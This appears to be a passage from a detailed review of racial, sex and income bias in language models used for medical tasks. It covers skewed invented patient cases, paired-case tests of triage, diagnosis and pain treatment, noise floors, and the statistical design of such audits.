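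In BERT, an early language model, accuracy in separating names by group was close to 100% for most pairs of groups. BERT could perfectly separate Black women's names from White women's names even when every name was a single token. Names from the same group but with different numbers of tokens were also easy to separate. The results were weaker in two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and none of the questions was medical. Still, the results show that name bias can persist when names have the same number of tokens. A paired-case test that uses names to signal race should therefore compare names with equal token counts, or it may mix the effect of race with the effect of token count.

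### Word splitting or word frequency?

Byte-pair encoding gives frequent strings their own tokens, so comparing whole words with split ones always partly compares common words with rare ones. A model that handles a split name or drug badly may have been trained on too little text about it. The drug-name results favour this explanation, since reliance on endings was related to frequency in the corpus but not to splitting.

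Splitting also cannot explain stereotypes that depend on explicit labels. Words such as "Black", "White", "woman" and "man" are common enough to have their own tokens in most English vocabularies. "Sarcoidosis" may be split into several tokens, but they are the same tokens whether the patient is a Black woman or a White man. The excess of Black women among GPT-4's invented sarcoidosis patients must therefore come mainly from something other than splitting, such as the training text or post-training.

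Splitting is most likely to contribute to bias on its own when it affects names, because the tokeniser splits names differently across groups. Researchers could isolate this effect by giving a model "Emily" as one token and then as two, which changes the split but not the name's history in the training text. If the clinical advice changed by more than the noise floor, splitting would be the cause, although the rarity of the forced split in training would also affect the model's response.

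A stronger test would train models on identical text with different tokenisers, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did, and then measure stereotypes as well as accuracy. On present evidence, developers have good reason to improve tokenisers to cut costs and better serve speakers of other languages, but doing so is unlikely to remove much clinical bias.

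## Who the models describe when asked to invent a patient

When language models invent patients with a disease, the mix of races and sexes often differs widely from that of real patients. This may be partly because a request for one case sounds like a request for a typical one. But models also get the proportions wrong when the prompt asks for accurate ones, and some of the groups they over-represent are a minority of the real patients.

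### The original test on GPT-4

Any single invented patient could be real, so detecting a skew requires many of them. Zack and colleagues wrote ten prompts for different kinds of text, such as case reports and one-line summaries, and ran each prompt 100 times for each of 18 diseases. They then compared the race and sex of the invented patients with published US estimates. They calculated that the resulting 1,000 patients per disease would usually be enough to detect a gap of 7 percentage points.

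Of the 1,000 sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 described, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. If it had picked race and sex independently, about 807 would have been Black women (0.966 × 0.835 × 1,000). The result therefore looks like two separate skews, with no extra link between the disease and Black women in particular.

GPT-4 also exaggerated real differences between the sexes. Rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis are more common in women, but when GPT-4 stated the patient's sex, it described a woman in 97% of rheumatoid arthritis cases and 96% of multiple sclerosis cases. For diseases that affect both sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, it described men more often. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where it overrepresented them.

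Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When the user claimed to teach medicine in Canada or Norway, GPT-4 made more of the patients White for most diseases, although Canada is more racially diverse than the United States. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group had little effect. Asking it to avoid bias led it to overrepresent women and Black patients across all the diseases, regardless of each disease's real demographic pattern.

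### The 2026 repeat on reasoning models

In May 2026, *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* repeated the test on OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both date from January 2025 and write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered each of ten prompts 100 times for each of 18 conditions, for a total of 36,000 vignettes across the two models.

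The table gives the median misrepresentation across the 18 conditions in percentage points, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

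GPT-4's median for Black patients was +15. The team counted a condition as significantly misrepresented if the share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points. o3-mini misrepresented 14 of the 18 conditions (78%), DeepSeek-R1 16 (89%) and GPT-4 12. For sex, the counts were 10 for o3-mini and 12 each for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4. Both new models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex had more real patients.

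The 20-point threshold is a poor test of whether models underrepresent small groups. If 6% of the real patients with a disease are Asian, a model that never describes an Asian patient is off by only 6 points. The models could therefore have medians of −5 and −4 even if they almost never described Asian patients for most diseases. Stereotypes also varied between models. GPT-4 had overrepresented Asian patients with hepatitis B, but o3-mini did not overrepresent them for any condition.

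The team read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 vignettes and found the choice of patient justified with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but no figures. A group can have a high rate of a disease without making up most of its patients, as in the US diabetes figures. Twenty vignettes is a small sample, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also uncertain because the team took GPT-4's figures from the 2024 paper instead of running that model again alongside the new ones. The new prompts specified a US population, which should have brought the results closer to US statistics if it had any effect. The data therefore show no sign of improvement, but they cannot establish that reasoning made the skew worse, which would require running the same model with and without its reasoning. The team also kept the first study's racial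 categories, which leave out Native American and multiracial patients.

### Chinese models and national surveys

A test built on American racial categories cannot show how models portray patients in other countries, or whether they misrepresent patients' education and income. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three Chinese models to invent patients with hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B. They excluded replies that left out required details or described people outside China, then compared the remaining 8,289 cases with national surveys. The diabetes cases illustrate how much the models' results differed.

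| Share of patients with diabetes | National surveys | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Low education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| Low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Overall, the three models overrepresented educated and wealthy patients, but Ernie underrepresented them for both hypertension and diabetes. Ernie also had the strongest bias towards men. In the survey data, men are a minority of real patients with hypertension, at 42.4%, but they make up 79.2% of those Ernie invented.

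Some of the differences between the models may come from their temperature settings. Liu and colleagues left each model at its default, which was 0.85 for Qwen, 0.70 for Ernie and 0.30 for Baichuan. If Baichuan assigned minority patients the correct probability of 7.5%, a temperature of 0.30 would cut their share of the output to about 0.02%. Its complete lack of minority patients is therefore weak evidence about what it had learned. Temperature cannot explain Qwen's excess of minority patients, because any setting below 1 reduces a minority's share.

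### Simulated patients with depression

A set of invented patients can have the right mix of identities but the wrong symptoms. Keough (2026) tested this in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* by fixing each patient's identity and having models supply the symptoms. The 120 identities combined race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Four inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each filled in mental-health questionnaires 30 times per identity under each of two prompt styles, giving 28,800 responses.

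The main comparison set simulated patients' scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, against those from a large US health survey. Keough limited it to cisgender patients (those whose gender identity matches their sex at birth) because the survey does not identify transgender people. The models' average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points above the survey averages in every group with survey data. Among the simulated patients, 18.2% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 7.5% of real adults. But none of the 14,400 simulated cisgender patients scored 20 or more, compared with about 0.6% of real adults.

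The errors also changed the differences between groups.

| Difference in average PHQ-8 score | Real adults | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

Here the models failed to reproduce two of the three racial differences and more than doubled the gap between income groups. A researcher who used these patients to study racial disparities in depression might wrongly conclude that there were hardly any. The models also gave transgender women an average of 10.1 points and cisgender women 7.4, but no suitable national data exist to check that difference.

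The overall inflation is less certain than the differences between groups in the table. The prompts described a clinical simulation, and people who seek care score higher than the general public. Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain in a comparison with ordinary primary-care patients. The survey also used interviewers, and people report fewer symptoms in an interview than on a form. An error that shifts every group's score equally does not affect the differences between groups.

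### A typical patient or a random one?

A single exam case can reasonably describe a typical patient. If a thousand doctors each wrote one about sarcoidosis without consulting each other, their patients would look much alike, but that would not mean the doctors were wrong about the disease. A model also answers each request separately, so the 97% figure might reflect how GPT-4 interpreted the request and be weak evidence of what it had learned.

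A "typical" patient can mean one from the group with the most patients or one from the group with the highest rate of the disease. White Americans outnumber Black Americans nearly five to one, so most patients with a disease will be Black only if the rate among Black people is nearly five times as high. The difference for hypertension is far smaller. If a model usually describes a patient with hypertension as Black, its output reflects the higher rate, which matches the phrase "more prevalent in" from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

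Some results fit neither meaning. In China, 79.5% of real patients with hypertension have little education, which is also a risk factor for the disease, but only 17.8% of the hypertension patients Qwen invented did. *Assessing Large Language Model Performance Related to Aging in Genetic Conditions* reports that one model described 7.3 boys for every girl when asked for children with genetic conditions. Removing the conditions that mainly affect one sex did not significantly change the ratios. Keough's audit prompted the models for statistically likely answers. The most common simulated score was 8, while the most common score among real adults is 0, so judging the models by the typical person makes their error larger.

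Asking models for the real proportions tests the objection directly. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, told five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to assign race according to US disease statistics and to avoid stereotypes. Each model generated 100 patients for each of ten diseases. All five models deviated significantly from the real racial distribution for all ten diseases. The average chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch, ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With five racial categories, a value of about 9.5 would be significant.

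That result rules out a simple misunderstanding of the request, but the models may have known the right proportions and been unable to follow them. Experiments outside medicine have found this problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B, so it had taken in the instruction. Across five such tasks, about 52% of its answers would have to change to match the target. When it described the distribution in one reply, the error was only 3%. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had found a similar gap with coin flips and survey opinions.

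This weakens the objection, since a clear request for a random draw doesn't produce one. It also weakens the case that the models encode false beliefs. Even the direction of a skew can be arbitrary. GPT-4o answered "heads" for 85% of fair coin flips, and a skew towards male patients with COVID-19 could be a similar default, unrelated to the disease.

Several further experiments could separate these explanations:

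- Researchers could ask a model what percentage of patients with each disease are Black, White, Hispanic or Asian, and compare its answer with the patients it invents. Wrong percentages would point to a false association, and correct ones to a failure of sampling.
- A single request for 100 patients who represent everyone with the disease would remove the invitation to describe one typical case. Keough names a prompt of this kind among the tests still needed.
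- A request for a patient with no disease named would reveal the model's default patient, which researchers could then subtract from the results for each disease.
- The same test on a model before and after post-training would show which stage produced the skew. In the experiments with letters and numbers, three models without post-training had average errors of about 20%, and their post-trained versions had errors of 34% to 54%.

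Another option is to train a model to sample properly and then repeat the vignette test. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, worked with a small Qwen model that gave "heads" a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. The best change to prompts or decoding removed only 19% of the model's sampling error. They then trained it on groups of its own answers, with a reward of

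2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other answers in the group)

If the target is 60% women and 90% of the other answers describe women, an answer describing another woman scores −0.6 and one describing a man scores +0.6. After one to three hours of training on a graphics processor, the probability of heads fell to 4.1%, still eight times too high. The model also became more accurate on types of distribution it had not trained on. If a model trained this way still produced too many Black patients with sarcoidosis when asked to sample real American patients, the likely cause would be what it had learned about the disease.

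### Why the skew matters in teaching cases and synthetic data

A skewed set of patients creates the same problem for the teacher or developer who uses it, whatever caused the skew. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) covers 72 studies of model-written teaching material, 42 of them aimed at undergraduates. GPT-4 and related models were the most common. Small panels of experts usually judged the results and often found the cases plausible.

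Judging cases one at a time cannot reveal a skew across the set. In Keough's audit, 97.3% of the simulated patients with at least moderate depression met a basic diagnostic rule, which requires marked low mood or loss of interest, even though the group as a whole was unrealistic. A student taking a small course could not detect the skew either. If 96.6% of generated patients with sarcoidosis are Black, a set of ten cases has about a 71% chance of containing only Black patients.

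Synthetic data could pass the skew on to other models. If a diagnostic model were trained on GPT-4's thousand patients with sarcoidosis, at most 34 of the patients in its training data would not be Black. If half of real patients were Black, that data would overstate the odds that a patient with the disease is Black by a factor of about 28.

Health records written by models have similar problems. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven open models on 20 diseases. In five of the models, the ratio of men to women differed significantly from the real ratio for 17 or 18 of the diseases. The usual exceptions were pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. Two small models seemed less biased, mainly because many of their records were unusable.

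Xing and Gouliev's results show that stating the right proportions in the prompt is unlikely to be enough when each request produces one patient. A safer method is to have ordinary software draw each patient's race, sex and age from disease statistics, then ask the model to write a case about that person. This corrects the mix of patients, but Keough's results suggest that the symptoms would still need checking against real data.

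## Whether advice changes when only the patient's identity changes

A model can overrepresent Black patients when it writes example cases of a disease, yet still give Black and White patients the same advice. Paired-case tests, which change only the patient's identity, measure differences in advice directly, but their results conflict. Several found that race, sex or income changed a diagnosis or triage level, while a large test of pain treatment from November 2026 found no reliable difference between patients. Much of the conflict comes from differences in test design and in how clear the right answer was in each case.

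### One kidney stone, eight patients

In one of the cases that Young and Matthews gave to language models, a 38-year-old has had pain in the left side since it came on suddenly three hours ago. The patient has vomited twice, is pacing the room and grimacing, and has blood in the urine, which suggests a kidney stone. Each model had to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose among no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid and a strong opioid.

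The team ran the case with eight patients, a man and a woman from each of four groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), and kept every other word the same. They compared the answers for the other seven patients with those for the White man. Nothing in the case makes race or sex a reason to treat the pain differently, so all eight patients should receive the same answers.

In a pilot version, the case also gave the patient's own rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of replies. A reply that copies the patient's rating cannot reveal bias in how the model judges pain, so the team replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

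Suppose a model recommends a strong opioid for a White man and a weak one for a Black woman whose case is otherwise identical. Her identity may have caused the difference, but the model might also have given different answers if it had received the White man's case twice.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this noise floor in a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in steps, from triage to prescribing and paperwork. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Two runs of the same case led to different actions in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria.

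Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the disagreement in three of the four models the team ran locally, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave conflicting answers.

A flip rate, the share of answers that change with the patient's identity, therefore means little without the noise floor for the same model and task. Young and Matthews report that in their earlier triage study, *EQUITRIAGE*, between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers changed when the patient's gender did, depending on the model. That study did not measure a noise floor for the same decisions, so nobody knows how many of these changes were noise.

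*Beyond Accuracy* has the same problem. Adding a sentence about race and sex to exam questions changed 20.3% of answers, but the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the paper doesn't report how often answers changed when the same question was rerun. It also compared each labelled case with an unlabelled one, so the figure includes any effect of adding a sentence at all. Some of the added sentences contradicted the case, as in one version that began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman".

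A flip rate close to the floor does not prove that a model is fair, either. If the model recommends a strong opioid with probability p for the White man and q for the Black woman, the expected share of pairs with different answers is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the average of the two patients' noise floors. The patient's identity adds only the square of the gap between p and q. If the White man gets the drug 60% of the time and the Black woman 50%, the floors are 48% and 50%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. A serious treatment gap of ten percentage points therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor of 49%.

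The direction of the changes is far more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, only the White man would get the drug in about 300, and only the Black woman in about 200. If identity made no difference, each number would be about 250, and chance alone would almost never produce a split of 300 to 200. McNemar's test compares these two numbers. It can miss a bias that favours one group in some cases and the other in the rest, because the two effects cancel out.

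### Seeds, names and the number of comparisons

A model's random choices start from a number called the seed. Using the same seed for both versions of a case gives them the same random numbers, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison. But if the floor is measured by repeating a case with new seeds, it should be compared with identity changes that also use new seeds. Ministral 3, one of the four models in the kidney-stone test, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of repeats with a new seed. When the identity changed and the seed stayed the same, only 7.6% of decisions changed. Comparing those two figures would suggest that changing the patient's identity made the model more consistent. When both the identity and the seed changed, the figure was 18.8%, close to the floor. In a larger panel that Young and Matthews tested later, using the same seed had no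 benefit for half of the 22 set-ups that accepted one.

Researchers can state a patient's race or imply it through a name. Post-training may teach a model to be careful when it reads a word like "Black", so an explicit label could hide a bias that a name would reveal. But names also suggest age, social class and region, and tokenisers split some groups' names into more tokens than others. Young and Matthews therefore used two names for each group. One model, Gemma 3, rated everyone else's pain slightly higher than the White man's. The average gap was 0.13 points when the White man was "Greg Baker" but only 0.01 when he was "Todd Walsh". If they had used only "Greg Baker", the model's response to that particular name might have looked like racial bias.

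The choice of cue also matters outside medicine. Young and Matthews cite work by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), who used 14.8 million prompts to compare cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, so conclusions about the size and direction of bias depended on the cue.

Large studies also need to correct for the number of comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,386 comparisons between patients whom a model treats identically would produce up to about 69 false alarms on average. Young and Matthews applied the Holm correction to each set of seven comparisons, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Their test on six cases could never meet that standard, because even if all six favoured the same patient, the p-value would be 2/2⁶, or 0.031. A lack of significant results from so few cases is very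 weak evidence that the model treats patients equally, which is why the team also used a set of 50.

### Early positive findings

Those 50 cases come from Q-Pain, a dataset that Logé, Ross and colleagues published in 2021. A clinician wrote cases about five kinds of pain, including cancer pain and pain after surgery. Young and Matthews report that, in the original tests, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients with some combinations of race and gender significantly differently. Neither model had been post-trained to follow instructions, so the result suggests that next-token prediction alone can produce unequal treatment.

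Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 200 patients from published case reports. They removed any mention of race, inserted one of four racial groups, and asked the models for a full report that included the expected cost and length of stay. GPT-3.5 projected a higher cost for the White patient in 59% of comparisons with a Black patient, and a longer stay in 58.5%. Reviewers also judged that White patients received clearly better treatment in the reports on 11 of the 200 cases. GPT-4's cost projections differed less by race, but its projections for length of stay showed a similar pattern to GPT-3.5's.

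These figures are hard to interpret as bias in advice. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study of a cost-prediction algorithm, Black patients cost less to treat than equally ill White patients. A model that predicts lower costs for Black patients may therefore be describing an unjust system accurately, whereas a model that recommends less care for them would add to the injustice. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 4,000 generated reports in each comparison described only 200 patients, and repeated reports about one patient are not independent evidence.

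In a second set of 200 patients, all of whom had died, GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.9% of the White versions and 61.3% of the Black ones. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so this gap could be due to chance.

### Emergency cases and exam questions

The largest study to find a difference is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*. The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, 31 of them with a social or demographic label, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations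 for mental health assessment six to seven times as often as other patients. High-income patients received more recommendations for advanced scans than low- or middle-income patients.

Noise is unlikely to explain these patterns. They remained after correction for multiple comparisons, and when the team ran 100 of the cases five times, the overall answers did not differ significantly between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that individual answers may still have changed often, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If so, the study would be poor evidence about any single patient, but its conclusions are about group averages.

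The results for Black patients are also the opposite of the undertreatment common in human care. More urgent care can still harm patients, because an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure them and a needless psychiatric assessment can delay treatment for the real problem.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested combinations of sex and race. They gave each patient in a set of real emergency records 12 identities, two sexes in each of six racial groups, creating 2,280 scenarios. Seven models then assigned triage levels. The models treated men and women differently, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others. A study that tested sex and race separately could miss this pattern.

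Lee and colleagues counted any change in triage level as bias, because the official triage guidelines have no separate rules for men and women. They acknowledge that sex can sometimes justify a different decision, so some of the changes they counted as bias may be medically sound.

Exam questions provide a clearer standard because each has a marked answer. For *FairMedQA* (2025), Xiao, Huang and colleagues turned 801 exam cases into 4,806 pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's identity. Young and Matthews report that accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points across 12 models. If the answer key is right for both versions, such a gap means that a model made more mistakes about one group.

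### When the diagnosis is uncertain

For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote clear and ambiguous cases of possible anorexia. In the clear version, the patient counts every calorie and fears gaining weight. In one ambiguous version, the patient has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, seems withdrawn, and denies being preoccupied with food. Each case opened with the patient's sex, race, age, income, English ability and place of residence. Ten models from five developers each diagnosed all 1,152 cases.

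The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time in the clear cases, whoever the patient was, but their diagnoses in the ambiguous cases varied greatly with the patient's identity. The depression figure below for Asian patients is calculated from the overall average and the rates for the other three groups.

| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with major depression |
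|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| Male | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Female | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The models diagnosed depression two and a half times as often in Black patients as in White patients with the same symptoms, which is a very large difference. The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is a ratio of odds. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients.

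It can be reasonable to give a patient's group more weight when the findings are ambiguous, but differences in how common a condition is across groups cannot fully explain the pattern. Anorexia is much more common in women, yet the models diagnosed it more often in men, except among Latino patients, where they diagnosed it in 99 of 720 answers about women and 7 of 720 about men.

Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gaps either. The team repeated 192 of the cases on eight of the models at a slightly different temperature, and 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same. Half of these cases were clear and half were ambiguous. Even if every change occurred in the ambiguous cases, only about 5% of their diagnoses would have changed.

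The test may exaggerate small biases, though, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.1 and could name only one diagnosis. In a simple choice between two diagnoses at that temperature, a model that gives depression a probability of 45% would name it about 12% of the time, and one that gives it 55% would name it about 88% of the time. The exaggerated bias matters in practice because it affects the final answer, which may be all a user sees, but the underlying association may be much weaker than the table suggests.

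The ten models never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about White women, but did so in about half of the answers about White men. A result this uniform across such different models could reflect an unnoticed difference in the text of the cases. McCalla and colleagues have published every case, so other researchers can check for this.

A patient's identity can also affect a model when the record does not state it. Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, took the social histories of 958 French hospital patients and removed all signs of sex. Nine models then guessed each patient's sex from details such as occupation, housing and smoking, on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for "uncertain". Most models linked manual work with men and homemaking with women. Several also linked smoking and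 drinking with men.

Some of these guesses follow real patterns, and students given the same task made similar ones. But the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 leaned strongly and confidently towards "male" overall, although only 52% of the patients were men. Models adapted for medicine leaned slightly further than their base models in the same direction. Ngo and colleagues did not ask for medical advice, so the experiment cannot show that the guesses affect treatment, but it suggests that deleting a patient's sex from a record may not stop a model from acting on an assumption about it.

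### The pain audit of November 2026

Young and Matthews had expected a different pattern. They predicted that stating race would make no difference, but that Black and Hispanic names would lead to lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids. They finalised these predictions only after seeing the first results, so they call their analysis exploratory.

In the first study, four open models assessed six cases, including the kidney stone, with the patient's race either stated or implied by a name. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pain ratings differed by at most 0.12 points on the 10-point scale. The opioid results were much less precise and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

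The second study tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 24 configurations. The team gave the six cases to all 24 and the 50 Q-Pain cases to 17 of them, and collected 58,080 responses.

Of the 1,386 comparisons between a patient and the White man, 25 were significant before correction for multiple comparisons and none were afterwards. A less strict correction, applied separately to each configuration and question, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, too small for a patient to notice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to the White man, which would matter if it also occurred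 in real use.

A result can be non-significant because the study was too small, so the team also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. The next table gives the results for the 238 comparisons on each question in the Q-Pain cases.

| Model's answer | Narrow margin | Wider margin | Margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating (0 to 10) | 237 within 0.25 points | 238 within 0.5 points | 0.253 points |
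| Opioid offered | 170 within 5 percentage points | 229 within 10 | 16.3 percentage points |
| High dose recommended | 118 within 5 percentage points | 222 within 10 | 15.7 percentage points |

There is therefore strong evidence that these models rate pain equally in this kind of case. The evidence on opioids rules out very large gaps but not gaps of several percentage points, which would affect many people if hospitals used such a model widely. Also, 9 of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid in at least 95% of responses, so they could hardly have offered one more often to anyone else.

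The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. The clinician who wrote the 50 cases had recommended the low dose in all of them. When race and sex were stated, one copy of Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for the White man in 6% of responses, while a small Llama model did so in 93%. Another copy of the same Gemma model, stored at higher numerical precision and run by a different provider, recommended the high dose 31% of the time, so a hospital cannot assume that test results for one copy of a model apply to another.

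An earlier study by Cameron Young, Enichen and colleagues (2025) also found no bias. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real pain cases from the MIMIC-IV hospital records, each with every combination of race and sex, making 480 versions per model. Neither race nor sex influenced the pain rating or the choice, order or dose of opioids. Young and Matthews, who are not connected with that team, note that the study did not report a noise floor, so the size of the bias it could have missed is unknown.

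### Stigmatising words and histories

The wording of a patient's notes can matter more than a racial label. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on notes about four often stigmatised conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each condition. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with ones that cast doubt on, blamed or insulted the patient. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

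Each model chose one of four treatments. For sickle cell pain, these ranged from a non-opioid to a large dose of a strong opioid. The least intensive choice scored 0, the two middle choices scored 50 and the most intensive scored 100. The team ran each note with 128 combinations of personal details so that the results would not depend on one patient.

All nine models chose less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence changed decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. The models also gave less favourable answers on a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes towards a patient. Raising the reasoning setting only partly reduced the effect, and asking the model to first rewrite the note in neutral terms helped even less.

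Some of the paired phrases differ in medical content as well as tone. In one pair, the stigmatising note has "frequently overuses oxycodone" where the neutral version has "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". A careful doctor might treat those two patients differently. More intensive care is also not always better. But changing "still has" to "is insisting" adds no medical fact, and it should not affect the dose a model recommends.

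A model can be biased against Black patients without knowing their race. Beach and colleagues found more language that undermines the patient's credibility in notes about Black patients. A model that ignored race but recommended less care when it encountered such language would recommend slightly less care for Black patients on average, and a test that changed only the racial label would miss this bias.

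Young and Matthews describe a study by Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) of how stigmatising facts about patients affect their priority in emergency triage. The study compared changes in priority with patients' actual outcomes, which helps to separate harmful changes from reasonable ones. Age and a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness, substance use or frequent visits led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not.

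### Why the results clash

The clearest explanation for the studies' different results is how much each task leaves to the model's judgement. In the eating-disorder study, the models agreed on the clear cases but diverged sharply by race on the ambiguous ones. In the pain audit, medical details accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the Q-Pain ratings, which left little for identity to influence. Harder questions about pain might give a different result. Young and Matthews cite a study of palliative care (treatment that aims to relieve suffering) by Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in which experts found bias in a third of GPT-4o's responses to prompts designed to provoke it.

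In a study by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), also cited in the pain audit, models judged applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only in the name. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

Newer models may also be less biased. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on Q-Pain, while the 17 later configurations in the 2026 audit mostly did not. However, the audit used different methods from the original experiment, so the change in models may not explain the whole difference. Progress on one task also does not necessarily carry over to another. The eating-disorder study found racial differences in all ten of its models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, and Mistral Large, one of the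 more advanced models, had the widest gap between Black and White patients in depression diagnoses.

Training text may affect the direction of a bias as well as its size. In the experiment by Maslenkova and colleagues, the small models trained on medical papers leaned towards fewer opioids for elderly patients, while those trained on general text tended towards more pain relief for them. Averaging across such models could hide both errors.

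In a study with 1.7 million answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, while a study with six cases can miss a large one. The size of a gap and its margin of error are therefore a better basis for comparing studies than whether each one reported "bias".

Finally, studies differ in whether the changed detail is medically relevant. Race gives no reason to change the painkiller for a broken bone, so any consistent effect of race is a fault. But homelessness can be a good reason to keep a patient in hospital overnight, and past substance use can affect the choice of opioid. A model's response to those facts may be appropriate in some cases and prejudiced in others. Researchers cannot tell which by counting changed answers, so they need patient outcomes, which Jarrett and colleagues used, or doctors' judgements about which changes are acceptable.

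Researchers could settle part of the disagreement with existing methods. They could give the same models clear and ambiguous versions of the same pain cases, stating race in one set, implying it through several names in another, and adding a social history in a third. If the racial gap appeared only in the ambiguous versions and exceeded the noise floor there, the eating-disorder result and the pain result would both be right.

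## What models know about race and about rare diseases

A model that gives every patient the same advice can still give bad advice, because it learned something false or learned too little. In a 2023 test, four leading chatbots all repeated debunked claims about race. For rare diseases, a model's first diagnosis is correct for anywhere from under 5% to over 80% of patients, depending on the model, the disease and how much of the patient's record it receives.

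### How race got into kidney and lung formulas

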